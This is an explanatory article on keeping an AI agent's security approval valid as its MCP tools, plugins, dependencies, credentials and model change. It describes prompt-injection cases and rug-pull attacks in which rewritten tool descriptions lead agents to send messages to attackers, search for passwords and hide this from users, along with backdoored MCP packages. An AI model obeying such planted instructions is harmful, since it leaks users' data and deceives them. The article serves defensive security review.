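# Re-verifying what an AI agent can do as its tools, plugins and dependencies change after deployment

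## What was approved, and what the agent can reach now

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software called the agent runtime runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function that the model can call through the runtime, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. Before a company deploys an agent, somebody usually checks a security property, which is a statement of what the agent must never be able to do, or must always do, that is precise enough to check.

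That check covers the agent only as it was that day. When a supplier later rewrites a tool, a developer installs a plugin, or a software library updates itself, the agent may be able to do things that nobody checked. Re-verification means checking the same property against what the agent can reach now, which requires knowing exactly what the first check covered.

Take a customer-support agent at an invented company. On the day of its approval it has three tools, all on the company's own server.

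| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | a ticket number | returns the text of the ticket |
| `lookup_customer` | a ticket number | returns the record of the customer who opened that ticket |
| `reply_to_customer` | a ticket number and a message | sends the message to that customer |

Customers forward emails, paste in error messages and quote couriers in their tickets, so `read_ticket` regularly brings in text written by other people.

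### One tool call, step by step

Many runtimes get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and a Linux Foundation body now governs it (Acharya and Gupta, 2026, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*). In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and it can run on the same machine as the runtime or on someone else's machine across the internet.

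Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The sequence below follows the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*.

1. The runtime sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The runtime merges the lists from all servers and places the result in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces its next output.
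3. The model outputs a structured request with the name `lookup_customer` and the ticket number.
4. The runtime finds the server that offers this tool and sends it a `tools/call` request with the name, the arguments and whatever credentials the server demands.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result. The runtime adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces either another call or its answer.

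The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". When the developer's own code executes a tool, the model receives only the tool's schema and result, not its implementation. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run both the code and the loop, and the developer normally sees a call only after it has happened. A company therefore can't use its own runtime to inspect every call to those tools beforehand.

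This division of labour makes an approval harder to keep valid, because a tool's code and its definition can change separately. If a server's operator replaces the code behind `lookup_customer` and leaves the definition alone, nothing in the model's context changes until odd results come back. A new description can also change the agent's behaviour while the code stays the same. Anthropic's API builds the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, from the tool definitions and the developer's own text. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences on each tool, including when to use it. With an outside server, someone outside the company writes those sentences, and they appear alongside the company's own instructions.

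The model itself needs no password or key. The runtime presents an access token to the server, and the server often uses its own credential for the service behind it, such as the customer database. What a call can reach therefore depends on credentials that don't appear in the tool's definition. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a server to refuse any token not issued for it, since otherwise an attacker could reuse one service's token at another. The protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), allows a server to return different tools for different tokens, so a reviewer who lists the tools with an administrator's token may approve a list that the agent never gets.

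The specification also allows the list to change over time. A runtime can subscribe to notices of changes, though the protocol does not guarantee their delivery. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol overview fetches the new list as soon as a notice arrives and passes it to the model without review, even in the middle of a conversation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that applications show which tools the model has. An agent that answers tickets overnight may have nobody to ask.

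### Registries, plugins and skills

Developers find MCP servers in a registry, a catalogue that lists servers and their versions. The official public registry, which the Model Context Protocol project runs and describes in *The MCP Registry*, holds no code. An entry for version 1.2.0 of a weather server, for example, points to a package on npm, a large public store of JavaScript software, or to the address of a remote server. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The project calls the registry's *Moderation policy* "quite permissive", and the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but very weak evidence of what the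 server does. The registry does not list private servers, like the one at the support company.

A plugin bundles several additions into one installation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can contain MCP servers, definitions of other agents to which the main one can delegate, and hooks, which are commands that the runtime executes at set moments, such as after every file edit. Anthropic notes in its documentation that an enabled plugin is part of every session, even those that don't use it, and that anything it runs has the user's privileges. The model never requests hooks, so a reviewer who reads only the tool list will not find them.

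Plugins can also contain skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, organized around a file named SKILL.md. Under the open Agent Skills format, an agent loads a skill in three stages. It loads the name and description at startup, the full instructions when a task seems to match, and the scripts or reference files only as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for PDF forms that includes a Python script for extracting form fields. The model can run this script without loading its text into the context. A skill can therefore bring new code to an agent through a command-line tool the agent already had, without changing the list that `tools/list` returns. Anthropic recommends thoroughly auditing any skill from a less trusted source, especially its code dependencies and any instructions that connect the agent to outside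 networks.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. A ticket might quote an email whose last line asks the reader to put the customer's full record into the next message. A human support worker would read that line as part of the email, but the model processes it in the same context as the company's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

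In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and planted hostile instructions in places such as file names, file contents and terminal output. In one case, a comment in a script told the agent to upload a private access key. An attack counted as a success only if it influenced what the agent did or decided, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted the text. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model that read the record of each run, and 15.4% as judged by automatic checks. On the first measure, success rates against individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

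These rates come mostly from one simple runtime, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to a support agent. Still, 3.2% is about one success in thirty attempts, and an attacker can make many attempts by opening more tickets. In the tests of defences, extra warnings in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% but made the agents somewhat worse at their ordinary work. Separate filter models gave limited protection. Whoever approves an agent that handles strangers' text should assume that some injected instructions will get through, and ask what the agent could then do.

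### Why the tool list is not enough

An agent's capability surface is everything it can read, change or contact through its tools, credentials, network access and other agents. The tool list is part of the evidence for this surface but a poor measure of its size. Every agent in the main *INFUSE* tests had one tool, which ran a single command in Bash, a standard command-line program. The agents used it to read and edit files, install packages and contact other machines.

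A change in credentials can expand what an agent can reach without changing its list of tools. If an administrator gives write access to the account behind a read-only database tool, the tool may keep the same name, description and schema. An agent can also gain tools while its credentials stay the same, which Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls "silent capability escalation". In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid because existing identity systems attest who the agent is but not what it can do.

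Tools that are harmless separately can be risky together. Acharya and Gupta give the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither is malicious, but an agent with both can send a file out of the company, so nobody can approve a new tool by looking at it alone. This problem comes up more often as agents gain tools that act on the world instead of only reading from it. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 MCP tools in which the share of these action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

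### What the approval establishes

The support agent's security property is that customer data reaches only its owner. On day 0 a reviewer checks this and records the approved baseline, which is the state of the tools, code, permissions and settings that the reviewer checked. For this agent, the baseline consists of the three tool definitions, the version of the server's code, the rights of its database account and the runtime settings. The record should also include the model's version, at least if the reviewer relied on tests of the agent's behaviour. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded thirteen times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant one.

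If the check was sound, the approval establishes that the property, P, holds for this recorded configuration, C₀. The result extends to a later configuration, C₁, only once someone shows that the differences between C₀ and C₁ cannot affect P. Any difference between the two configurations is drift, whether harmless or hostile.

Zhou turns the dependence on one configuration into a rule that software can enforce. The agent's certificate contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying data change. Zhou computes it from the agent's complete set of tools, with an identifier, a version and a further hash for each one. Whenever the agent asks for access to a protected resource, a verifier computes the hash again from the tools present at that time, t, and grants access only if

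H(t) = H(certificate).

The fingerprint does not include conversations or stored memories, so ordinary use leaves the certificate valid. It covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the public description (name, version and schema) of closed-source ones. If a supplier changes a closed-source tool's code but not its description, the tool will still pass.

The rule deliberately does not distinguish minor changes from major ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's source code breaks the match just as adding a new tool does, and the mismatch alone doesn't show whether P still holds. Someone has to find out, and someone has to decide whether the agent keeps working in the meantime.

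On day 40 the support company adds a calendar server so that the agent can arrange repair visits. The server's one tool, `create_invitation`, sends an invitation to any email address. The three original tools, the code behind them and the database account all still match their entries in the baseline. But the approval is now in doubt, because the reviewer approved the agent with three tools and it now has a fourth.

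## Which changes can undo an approval

The calendar server is an easy change to notice because someone at the support company chose to install it. Most changes reach an agent without such a decision. They can come from suppliers, hosting companies, administrators, model providers, attackers and sometimes the agent itself. For each kind of change, the operator (the company or person who runs the agent) needs to know who can make it, whether anyone would notice it, and what it could break.

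### New tools and servers

A developer or administrator usually adds a server by installing it or listing it in a configuration file, so the operator can see the change. Even a non-malicious server can break the security property. The support agent's original tools don't let the model choose an address to write to, but `create_invitation` does. Because an invitation can also contain text, an attacker can now use a line injected into a ticket to try to make the agent send a customer's record to a stranger.

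A new server can also change how the agent uses its old tools. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a trusted server that sent email and to a second server with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description contained instructions about email, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had specified someone else. The model didn't have to call the addition tool, because the runtime puts every tool's description in the model's context.

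Sometimes an agent's tools change without any decision by the operator. Endor Labs analysed a group of npm packages containing malware that installs a hostile MCP server in Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools. The operator would find that server only by comparing the runtime's current configuration with the approved one.

Other servers are malicious from the start. According to UpGuard, a malware operation called SmartLoader spent three months building up fake GitHub accounts before it submitted a doctored server for the Oura health-tracking ring to a registry in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware before the agent's first tool call. Monitoring for later changes doesn't protect against these servers, because the malware is already present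 when the reviewer approves them.

### Rewritten descriptions and schemas

Whoever controls a server can rewrite its tool definitions at any time, and the runtime may pass the new text to the model without showing it to anyone. A hostile change made after approval is called a rug pull, a term Invariant Labs applied to MCP on 1 April 2025. Six days later the company published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

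In the demonstration, the user approved a tool that returned a random fact. On its second launch, the server replaced the tool's harmless description with instructions about a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. The agent's next WhatsApp message went to the attacker's number with the user's message history attached. The user still had to confirm the message, but Cursor's dialog left most of the text off screen. Runtimes at the time showed tool descriptions only at approval, if at all, and did not notify users when the descriptions changed. Isolating the hostile server's code would not have helped, because the server only supplied text.

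Fogel (2026) reported in *Deadbugz* a live campaign built on the same idea. The campaign's server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarize it. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it returned new text that directed the agent to look for keys and passwords and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who made two test calls and read the definitions would have seen nothing wrong. A fingerprint of the server's code would not have revealed the switch either, because the hostile text was in the code from the beginning. Fogel's team at the security company Pillar confirmed the switch by sending the server harmless requests and reading its public source code.

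The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's files. On 10 August 2026 one GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Two days later, Pillar reported that no project had merged any of them through GitHub's normal process, and it named no victims.

A changed schema can also leak data. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, the tool for adding numbers had an extra text argument, and Cursor filled it with the user's private key. If an honest supplier adds an optional "notes" field, the model still has a new place to put data, and the server's operator receives whatever it puts there.

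### New code behind the same definition

The publisher of a package, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can replace the package's code. An operator who installs the package can at least see a new version number. With a remote server, the operator normally cannot see the code or which version is running.

The best-known case is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi, the security company that exposed it, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain linked to the package's developer. Nothing else changed, so the model had the same tool and received the same success messages.

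ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The change went eight days without a public warning. Koi's automated scanner flagged the version because its behaviour had changed, and researchers then found the line. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

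Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the `postmark-mcp` package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. Anyone who approved the package because of its name had therefore made a mistake before the code changed.

A similar package, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, followed within a week. Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* explains that from version 1.0.6 it gave an outsider remote control of the machine. A Checkmarx researcher reported it to npm on 1 October 2025. Koi found that one of its two backdoors opened during installation, before a reviewer could have tested the tool.

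### The address or command behind a name

An entry in a runtime's configuration file has a name, such as "calendar", and either the address of a remote server or the command that starts a local one. Anyone who can edit the file can change the address or command without changing the name.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor did not check whether an approved entry had changed. (The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once, then trusted its name. In the demonstration, a user of a shared project approved an entry that ran a harmless command. The researchers then replaced the command with one that gave them remote access to the user's machine. Cursor ran the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again.

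Check Point looked for the flaw deliberately and reported it on 16 July 2025. Cursor fixed it on 29 July, although its release notes did not specifically mention the problem. Since then, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. According to Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

That fix covers changes to the file, but a remote server can move while the file stays the same. Its owner can point the same domain name at a different machine, perhaps another company's. The tools may look and behave as before, but the new host receives every argument and access token that the runtime sends. If the support company's ticket server moved to an outside host, another company would receive customer records from the first call, even if nobody meant harm. Attackers also move their servers. Fogel lists an earlier address for the Deadbugz server at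 a different hosting service.

### Dependencies

Most servers depend on packages that other people maintain, and those packages have their own dependencies. A maintainer can publish an update at any time, and some launchers install the newest version when a server starts, so the code can change while the operator's configuration stays the same.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a harmless example from the lab of Corelight, a security company. An administrator's workstation was set to run one exact release of an MCP server, but in five weeks that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. The launcher, uvx, had skipped the project's list of exact versions and looked up the packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

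On 24 March 2026 the same launcher delivered malware to an engineer at the company FutureSearch. The engineer used Cursor, which started a FutureSearch MCP server through uvx. That server depended on LiteLLM, a library for calling different companies' language models, and accepted the newest version. According to FutureSearch's timeline, an attacker uploaded a poisoned version to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, at 10:52 UTC, and the server downloaded it six minutes later. The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* notes that the attack involved no prompt injection. The engineer discovered it only because the laptop had slowed almost to a halt.

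Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version in that time. A daily scan of PyPI at a random time would have had about a 3% chance of falling within those 40 minutes. FutureSearch (2026) found no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, so the attacker had apparently uploaded the package straight to PyPI, and reading the project's source code would not have helped either.

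LiteLLM tightened its security after an incident in March. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contained* that on 21 October its release pipeline nevertheless published version 1.107.0 with malware that steals credentials. Jensen and Wang acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the earlier hardening had not prevented this. An operator would be unwise to skip a check because a supplier has promised to improve its security.

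A malicious package can be several levels of dependency below anything the operator chose. In 2025 attackers published malicious versions of `debug`, `chalk` and other small npm packages. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, these are indirect dependencies of the official MCP development kit for TypeScript, so they could reach many unrelated servers. Attackers can also add a malicious dependency later. Koi describes a campaign called GlassWorm in which attackers published a clean editor extension, waited for people to install it, and then issued an update that listed a malicious extension as a dependency. The editor installed the malicious extension for every existing user.

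### Credentials

When an administrator gives a tool's account more rights, the only record may be in the database or cloud service that grants them, which a different team often runs. Suppose somebody creating a new report gives the support agent's database account access to payment details. A bug in `lookup_customer` that could once have exposed a postal address could now expose a card number.

The damage a malicious change could do depends on what else the credentials give access to. In one week, the MCP servers on the Corelight workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Malicious code in any of the servers' dependencies would have had the same access.

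A credential can also give access to more than it did before, even if its permissions stay the same, because the data it can reach change. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces a breach in October 2026 to a key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks. The key could only read from one storage area, which held records of coding-agent sessions. A small number of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to get into other systems at Cursor. A permission list that described the key as "read-only" would have been accurate but would have badly understated the risk.

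### The runtime, its settings and the model

The attacker then used one of the stolen credentials to reach the marketplace from which Cursor's users install editor extensions. On 29 October the attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there as versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Users had approved an extension from Anthropic, but Anthropic had not made these copies. They existed only on the cache that served the marketplace, and the source behind the cache was not altered.

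Cursor's monitoring detected the wider intrusion, and the company removed the extension after about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to set up lasting remote access. This failed on most machines because of errors in the extension's code and a lack of administrator rights, but the extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker and left the attacker's key behind.

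Changed settings can undo an approval without any new software. An administrator might switch off the confirmation step for outgoing messages so that the agent can work overnight, and every tool would still match its entry in the baseline. Settings can also arrive with a project that a developer downloads. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes an MCP server in a registry whose package was clean but whose linked GitHub repository contained malicious settings files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. Opening the repository in either program started the malware. In the LiteLLM and Cursor cases, by contrast, the source was clean and the delivered copy was not, so a reviewer has to examine whatever the machine will load.

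The model can change too. A company that requests a model by a general name, without a fixed version, may get a different model when the provider updates what the name refers to. The update can change how often the agent obeys injected instructions and how it chooses among its tools, even though it adds no new tools or rights. Earlier tests of the agent's behaviour may therefore no longer apply.

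### What the agent adds for itself

An agent that can run commands can install a package, save a script for later use or add a server to its own configuration. These changes don't have to appear in the tool list, and anyone whose text the agent reads can try to cause them. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package.

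An agent can add to its own capabilities without an attacker's involvement. A coding agent that writes a helpful script on Monday may run it on Friday with different data, and by then nobody may remember that the script was never part of the baseline. The support agent cannot write and run scripts with its three original tools. If the company gave it a command line, it could, and the approved tool list would describe only what it started with.

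### Have hostile changes harmed anyone?

Two security companies differ on how real the threat is because they are describing different events, and both descriptions are fair. PolicyLayer's reference on MCP security uses Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment as its real-world example and labels it "documented research, not an in-the-wild compromise". Koi called `postmark-mcp` the "first sighting of a real world malicious MCP server".

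The WhatsApp experiment and the Cursor configuration flaw were demonstrations. They show that the attacks worked on real software, but not that they harmed anyone.

`postmark-mcp` was an installable package with a real backdoor. OSV's public malware database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which draws on Google's open-source security team, also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The backdoor probably did copy somebody's email, but neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim. Koi's figure of about 300 affected organisations is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. If that is right, the weekly rate can't have lasted much more than a week, and Koi's figure looks high.

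The FutureSearch case involved confirmed harm to a named victim. The malware reached an engineer's machine through an MCP server in ordinary use and ran there. FutureSearch reported that none of its users were affected. The hostile change was in a dependency, not in a tool's description, and the attacker was not targeting MCP in particular.

So hostile changes underneath a working MCP server have hit at least one named victim. No one has yet confirmed a case where someone rewrote the definition of a live, approved tool and harmed an identifiable user. Deadbugz comes closest, since Pillar saw the live server change its text. The lack of named victims of such an attack is only weak evidence that there were none, because victims may stay silent and, as Invariant Labs pointed out, the user's log may show calls only to trusted tools.

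For an operator, the confirmed harm matters more than the best-known demonstration. A check that compared only tool definitions would have caught the WhatsApp attack if it had run again after the second launch, but it would have missed both `postmark-mcp` and the poisoned LiteLLM.

### Evidence that would reveal each change

| Change | Evidence that would reveal it | What may still look normal |
|---|---|---|
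| New tool or server | The present tool list and runtime configuration, compared with the baseline | Every tool that was already there |
| Rewritten description or schema | The full definitions, fetched again during use as well as at connection | The tool's name, the server's version and its code |
| New code behind the same definition | A fingerprint of the installed code; for a remote server, behavioural probes and records of where data went | The tool definition |
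| Different address or command | The whole configuration entry, plus the host that the address now leads to | The entry's name and the tool's answers |
| Dependency update | The list of packages actually installed, with exact versions and fingerprints | The server's own version number |
| Wider credentials | The rights recorded in the service that grants them, and what the data behind them now include | Everything on the agent's side |
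| Changed runtime or settings | Fingerprints of the installed runtime and extensions, and all settings files, including those inside projects | The tool list and the advertised version |
| New model version | The exact model version in use, and repeated tests of the agent's behaviour | All tools, code and permissions |
| Tools or skills added by the agent | New files, packages and configuration entries on the machine where it runs | The tool list |

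## State the security property so that a new tool can be checked against it

Whether a change matters depends on the security property, and a property written as an ordinary sentence is often too vague to decide. The support agent's property is that customer data reaches only its owner. If another company runs the language model, this was literally false on day 0, because that company's machines process every record the agent looks up. On day 40, it is unclear whether the property allows the calendar service to receive a customer's email address, which it needs to send an invitation.

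A checkable security property names the data, the places where the data may go and the result that must never occur. For the support agent, the property could be that no part of a customer's record may leave the company's approved systems, except in a message to that customer. The approved systems are the ticket server, the customer database and the model provider. Suppose the company decides to trust the calendar service with whatever an invitation contains and adds it to that list. The reviewer must still check whether the new tool, `create_invitation`, lets any part of a customer's record reach a stranger.

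### Tools as rules

A reviewer can write each tool as a rule that states what the tool needs and what it yields. The reach of a set of tools T, written R(T), is everything the agent can obtain by starting with what it has at the beginning of a session and applying the rules until they yield nothing new. The security property holds if R(T) does not contain the forbidden result.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, computes reach in rounds. If C₀ is what the agent starts with, then

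Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {whatever is yielded by rules whose needs are all in Cᵢ}.

Every round except the last adds at least one item from a finite list, so the procedure must stop. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that this is the same computation as evaluating a program in propositional Datalog, a simple language of if-then rules from database research. An operator can therefore use existing Datalog software. If the forbidden result turns up, a reviewer can trace by hand the sequence of rules that produced it.

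The support agent has these rules:

| Tool | Needs | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | the ticket number | the ticket's text, which may include a stranger's instructions and email address |
| `lookup_customer` | the ticket number | the customer's record |
| `reply_to_customer` | the ticket number and some text | that text, delivered to the customer |
| `create_invitation` | an email address and some text | that text, delivered to the address |

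The table assumes that the model may call any tool at any time and copy anything in its context into any argument. This assumption is pessimistic because models ignore most injected instructions, but the property concerns what the agent must never be able to do.

Writing the rules down also exposes a gap in the first approval. Both `lookup_customer` and `reply_to_customer` take a ticket number from the model. If the model could choose any number, an attacker could open a ticket, ask for the record behind somebody else's ticket and receive it in the reply, without any new tool. The property held on day 0 only if the server rejected every number except the current ticket's and the agent started each ticket with an empty context. Suppose both conditions were met and the reviewer recorded them in the baseline.

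### The path to a stranger

A customer forwards a stranger's email in a ticket. The email ends with an instruction for the agent to send the customer's record to the stranger's address. With the three original tools, the computation is as follows.

1. `read_ticket` and `lookup_customer` need only the ticket number, which the agent has. The context can now contain the stranger's instruction, the stranger's address and the customer's record.
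2. `reply_to_customer` has a ticket number and some text. The record can reach the customer, which the property permits.
3. No rule yields anything new. The record can't reach the stranger.

On its own, `create_invitation` does nothing, because the agent starts with a ticket number and no email address. With all four tools, step 1 is the same, but in step 2 `create_invitation` has an address from the forwarded email and text from the database, so it delivers the record to the stranger. If t is the new tool, the forbidden result is in R(T ∪ {t}) but in neither R(T) nor R({t}).

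Spera proves the general point that two safe sets of items can become unsafe when combined. In the proof, u₁ and u₂ together yield a forbidden item, f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but an agent with both can. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about such combinations for decades.

Spera's proof keeps the rules fixed while the agent gains items, so the failure requires a rule with at least two needs. New tools bring new rules, and then a chain of rules with one need each is enough to cause the failure, as with the earlier pair of tools that read files and send email. Rules with several needs are common anyway, and Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks. These were ordinary dependencies rather than security failures, such as an agent needing both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

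The failing path depends on the model being able to choose both the address and the text. If `create_invitation` took only a ticket number and a time, and the server filled in the customer's own address and a standard message, the tool could still arrange repair visits but could not send a record to a stranger.

### What additions and removals can break

Adding a rule never takes away a step that was available before. If T′ contains every tool in T, then R(T′) contains everything in R(T). A "never" property can therefore fail when someone adds a tool, but not when someone only removes one. If an operator uninstalls the calendar server and nothing else changes, they don't need to check again whether records can reach strangers.

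"Always" properties are different because removing a component can break them, even though the agent can then do less. For example, if the company also requires every outgoing message to be logged, removing the logging component can break that requirement.

| Property | Adding a tool | Removing a component | Replacing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record never reaches a stranger | Can break it | Cannot break it if no other rule changes | Can break it |
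| Every outgoing message enters the log | Can break it, if the new tool sends without logging | Can break it, if the component did the logging | Can break it |

The reviewer should judge a removal by how it changes the rules. If the agent can't send messages once the log is gone, the logging requirement still holds. If it can still send them, the rule for sending no longer requires a log entry, and the agent can do something it couldn't do before. An administrator who turns off a confirmation step also removes a condition from a rule while leaving the tool in place, which can enlarge the agent's reach. Replacing a tool removes one rule and adds another, so the reviewer has to consider both changes.

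### The twenty-first tool

Adding a tool to an agent that already has 20 creates 20 new pairs of tools, 190 new triples, and more than a million new combinations in total. Invariant Labs (2025) argues that securing an agent requires considering all possible combinations, since the agent may use any of them while it runs.

The rules let a reviewer check a new tool without listing a million combinations, which would be too many to read. The reviewer using Spera's method first checks whether the current reach already contains everything the new tool needs. If it doesn't, the tool changes nothing for now, but its rule must stay on file because a later tool may supply what is missing. If it does, software adds what the tool yields and continues the rounds from there. The work grows roughly in proportion to the total size of the rules rather than the number of combinations.

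The difficult part is getting the rules right. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, studies manifests, the files that state what each tool may read and where its output may go. If M people independently write policies for data sources, and each policy is wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one error leaves an accepted path for a leak is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

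In simulated catalogues, the policies blocked 92% of attacks regardless of the number of tools. But the chance that a catalogue contained at least one open path rose from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200. An attacker needs only one open path, so a high blocking rate is poor evidence that a large catalogue is safe.

Real errors may be less independent than the formula assumes. In a pilot with 15 language models as authors, Karunanithi found that errors clustered by author, so a catalogue of 200 tools behaved like about five independent decisions instead of 60. At the same 8% error rate, five decisions would give a 34% chance of an open path, compared with 99% for 60 decisions, but a mistaken author may have mislabelled dozens of tools in the same way. A check of the labels by a second author would help more than a second check by the first.

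### Rules that bar a combination

Many operators won't write a full set of rules, but they can still check whether an agent combines a few dangerous abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily make an agent with all three hand over private data. MCP makes the combination more likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also provide all three abilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by attackers, open private code repositories and publish their contents in pull requests.

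Willison's list of outward channels includes web requests, images that a program loads from the internet and links that a user might click. Even with only its original tools, the support agent could follow an injected instruction to put the customer's record into the web address of a link and send that link to the customer. The property permits this message, but if the customer clicked the link, the record would go to the attacker. The rules above missed this path because they covered the message only until it arrived. The first approval therefore also depended on `reply_to_customer` removing links and remote images, and the baseline should record that it does.

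Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include actions. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. The developer can have the assistant accept email only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or restrict it to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. The support agent had the last of these restrictions on day 0, because it could write only to the customer whose ticket it was handling, but adding `create_invitation`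 removed that restriction.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order of these steps matters, and a plain list of tools would not show it.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes, since the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and state changes as "safe" if the agent had no private data. An agent can do harm without seeing anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Under that reading the rule holds, but it depends on a judgement about which systems matter. Suppose a calendar agent reads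 strangers' messages and has no access to customer records. An attacker could still fill every repair slot with false bookings, so the rule would cover this agent only if the company counted its calendar as sensitive.

Meta says the rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The support agent could send a record to a mistyped address without an attacker being involved. The reviewer can include this case by assuming that the model may invent an address. The new path is then available even when no stranger has written anything.

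These tests can also stop useful work. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) tested controls for coding agents on 12 harmless workflows and 12 five-stage attacks. A yes/no lock on untrusted material rejected 10 of the harmless workflows. A policy that judged each step separately missed four attacks, because steps that look harmless individually can together cause a leak. The team's own system, which uses four levels of trust and two of sensitivity and follows data through shared files, stopped all 12 attacks and rejected no harmless workflows. But with only 12 harmless cases, its true rejection rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

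More evidence about a tool doesn't necessarily make it easier to approve. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether to admit a tool. With the most evidence, including analysis of the tool's code, a set of logical rules and a language model each restricted six of eight harmless tools and rejected the other two. One of the rejected tools, meant for administrators, could run code, start other programs and capture the screen. Rejecting it is reasonable given what an attacker could do with it, but a company that needs the tool will have to find restrictions it can accept.

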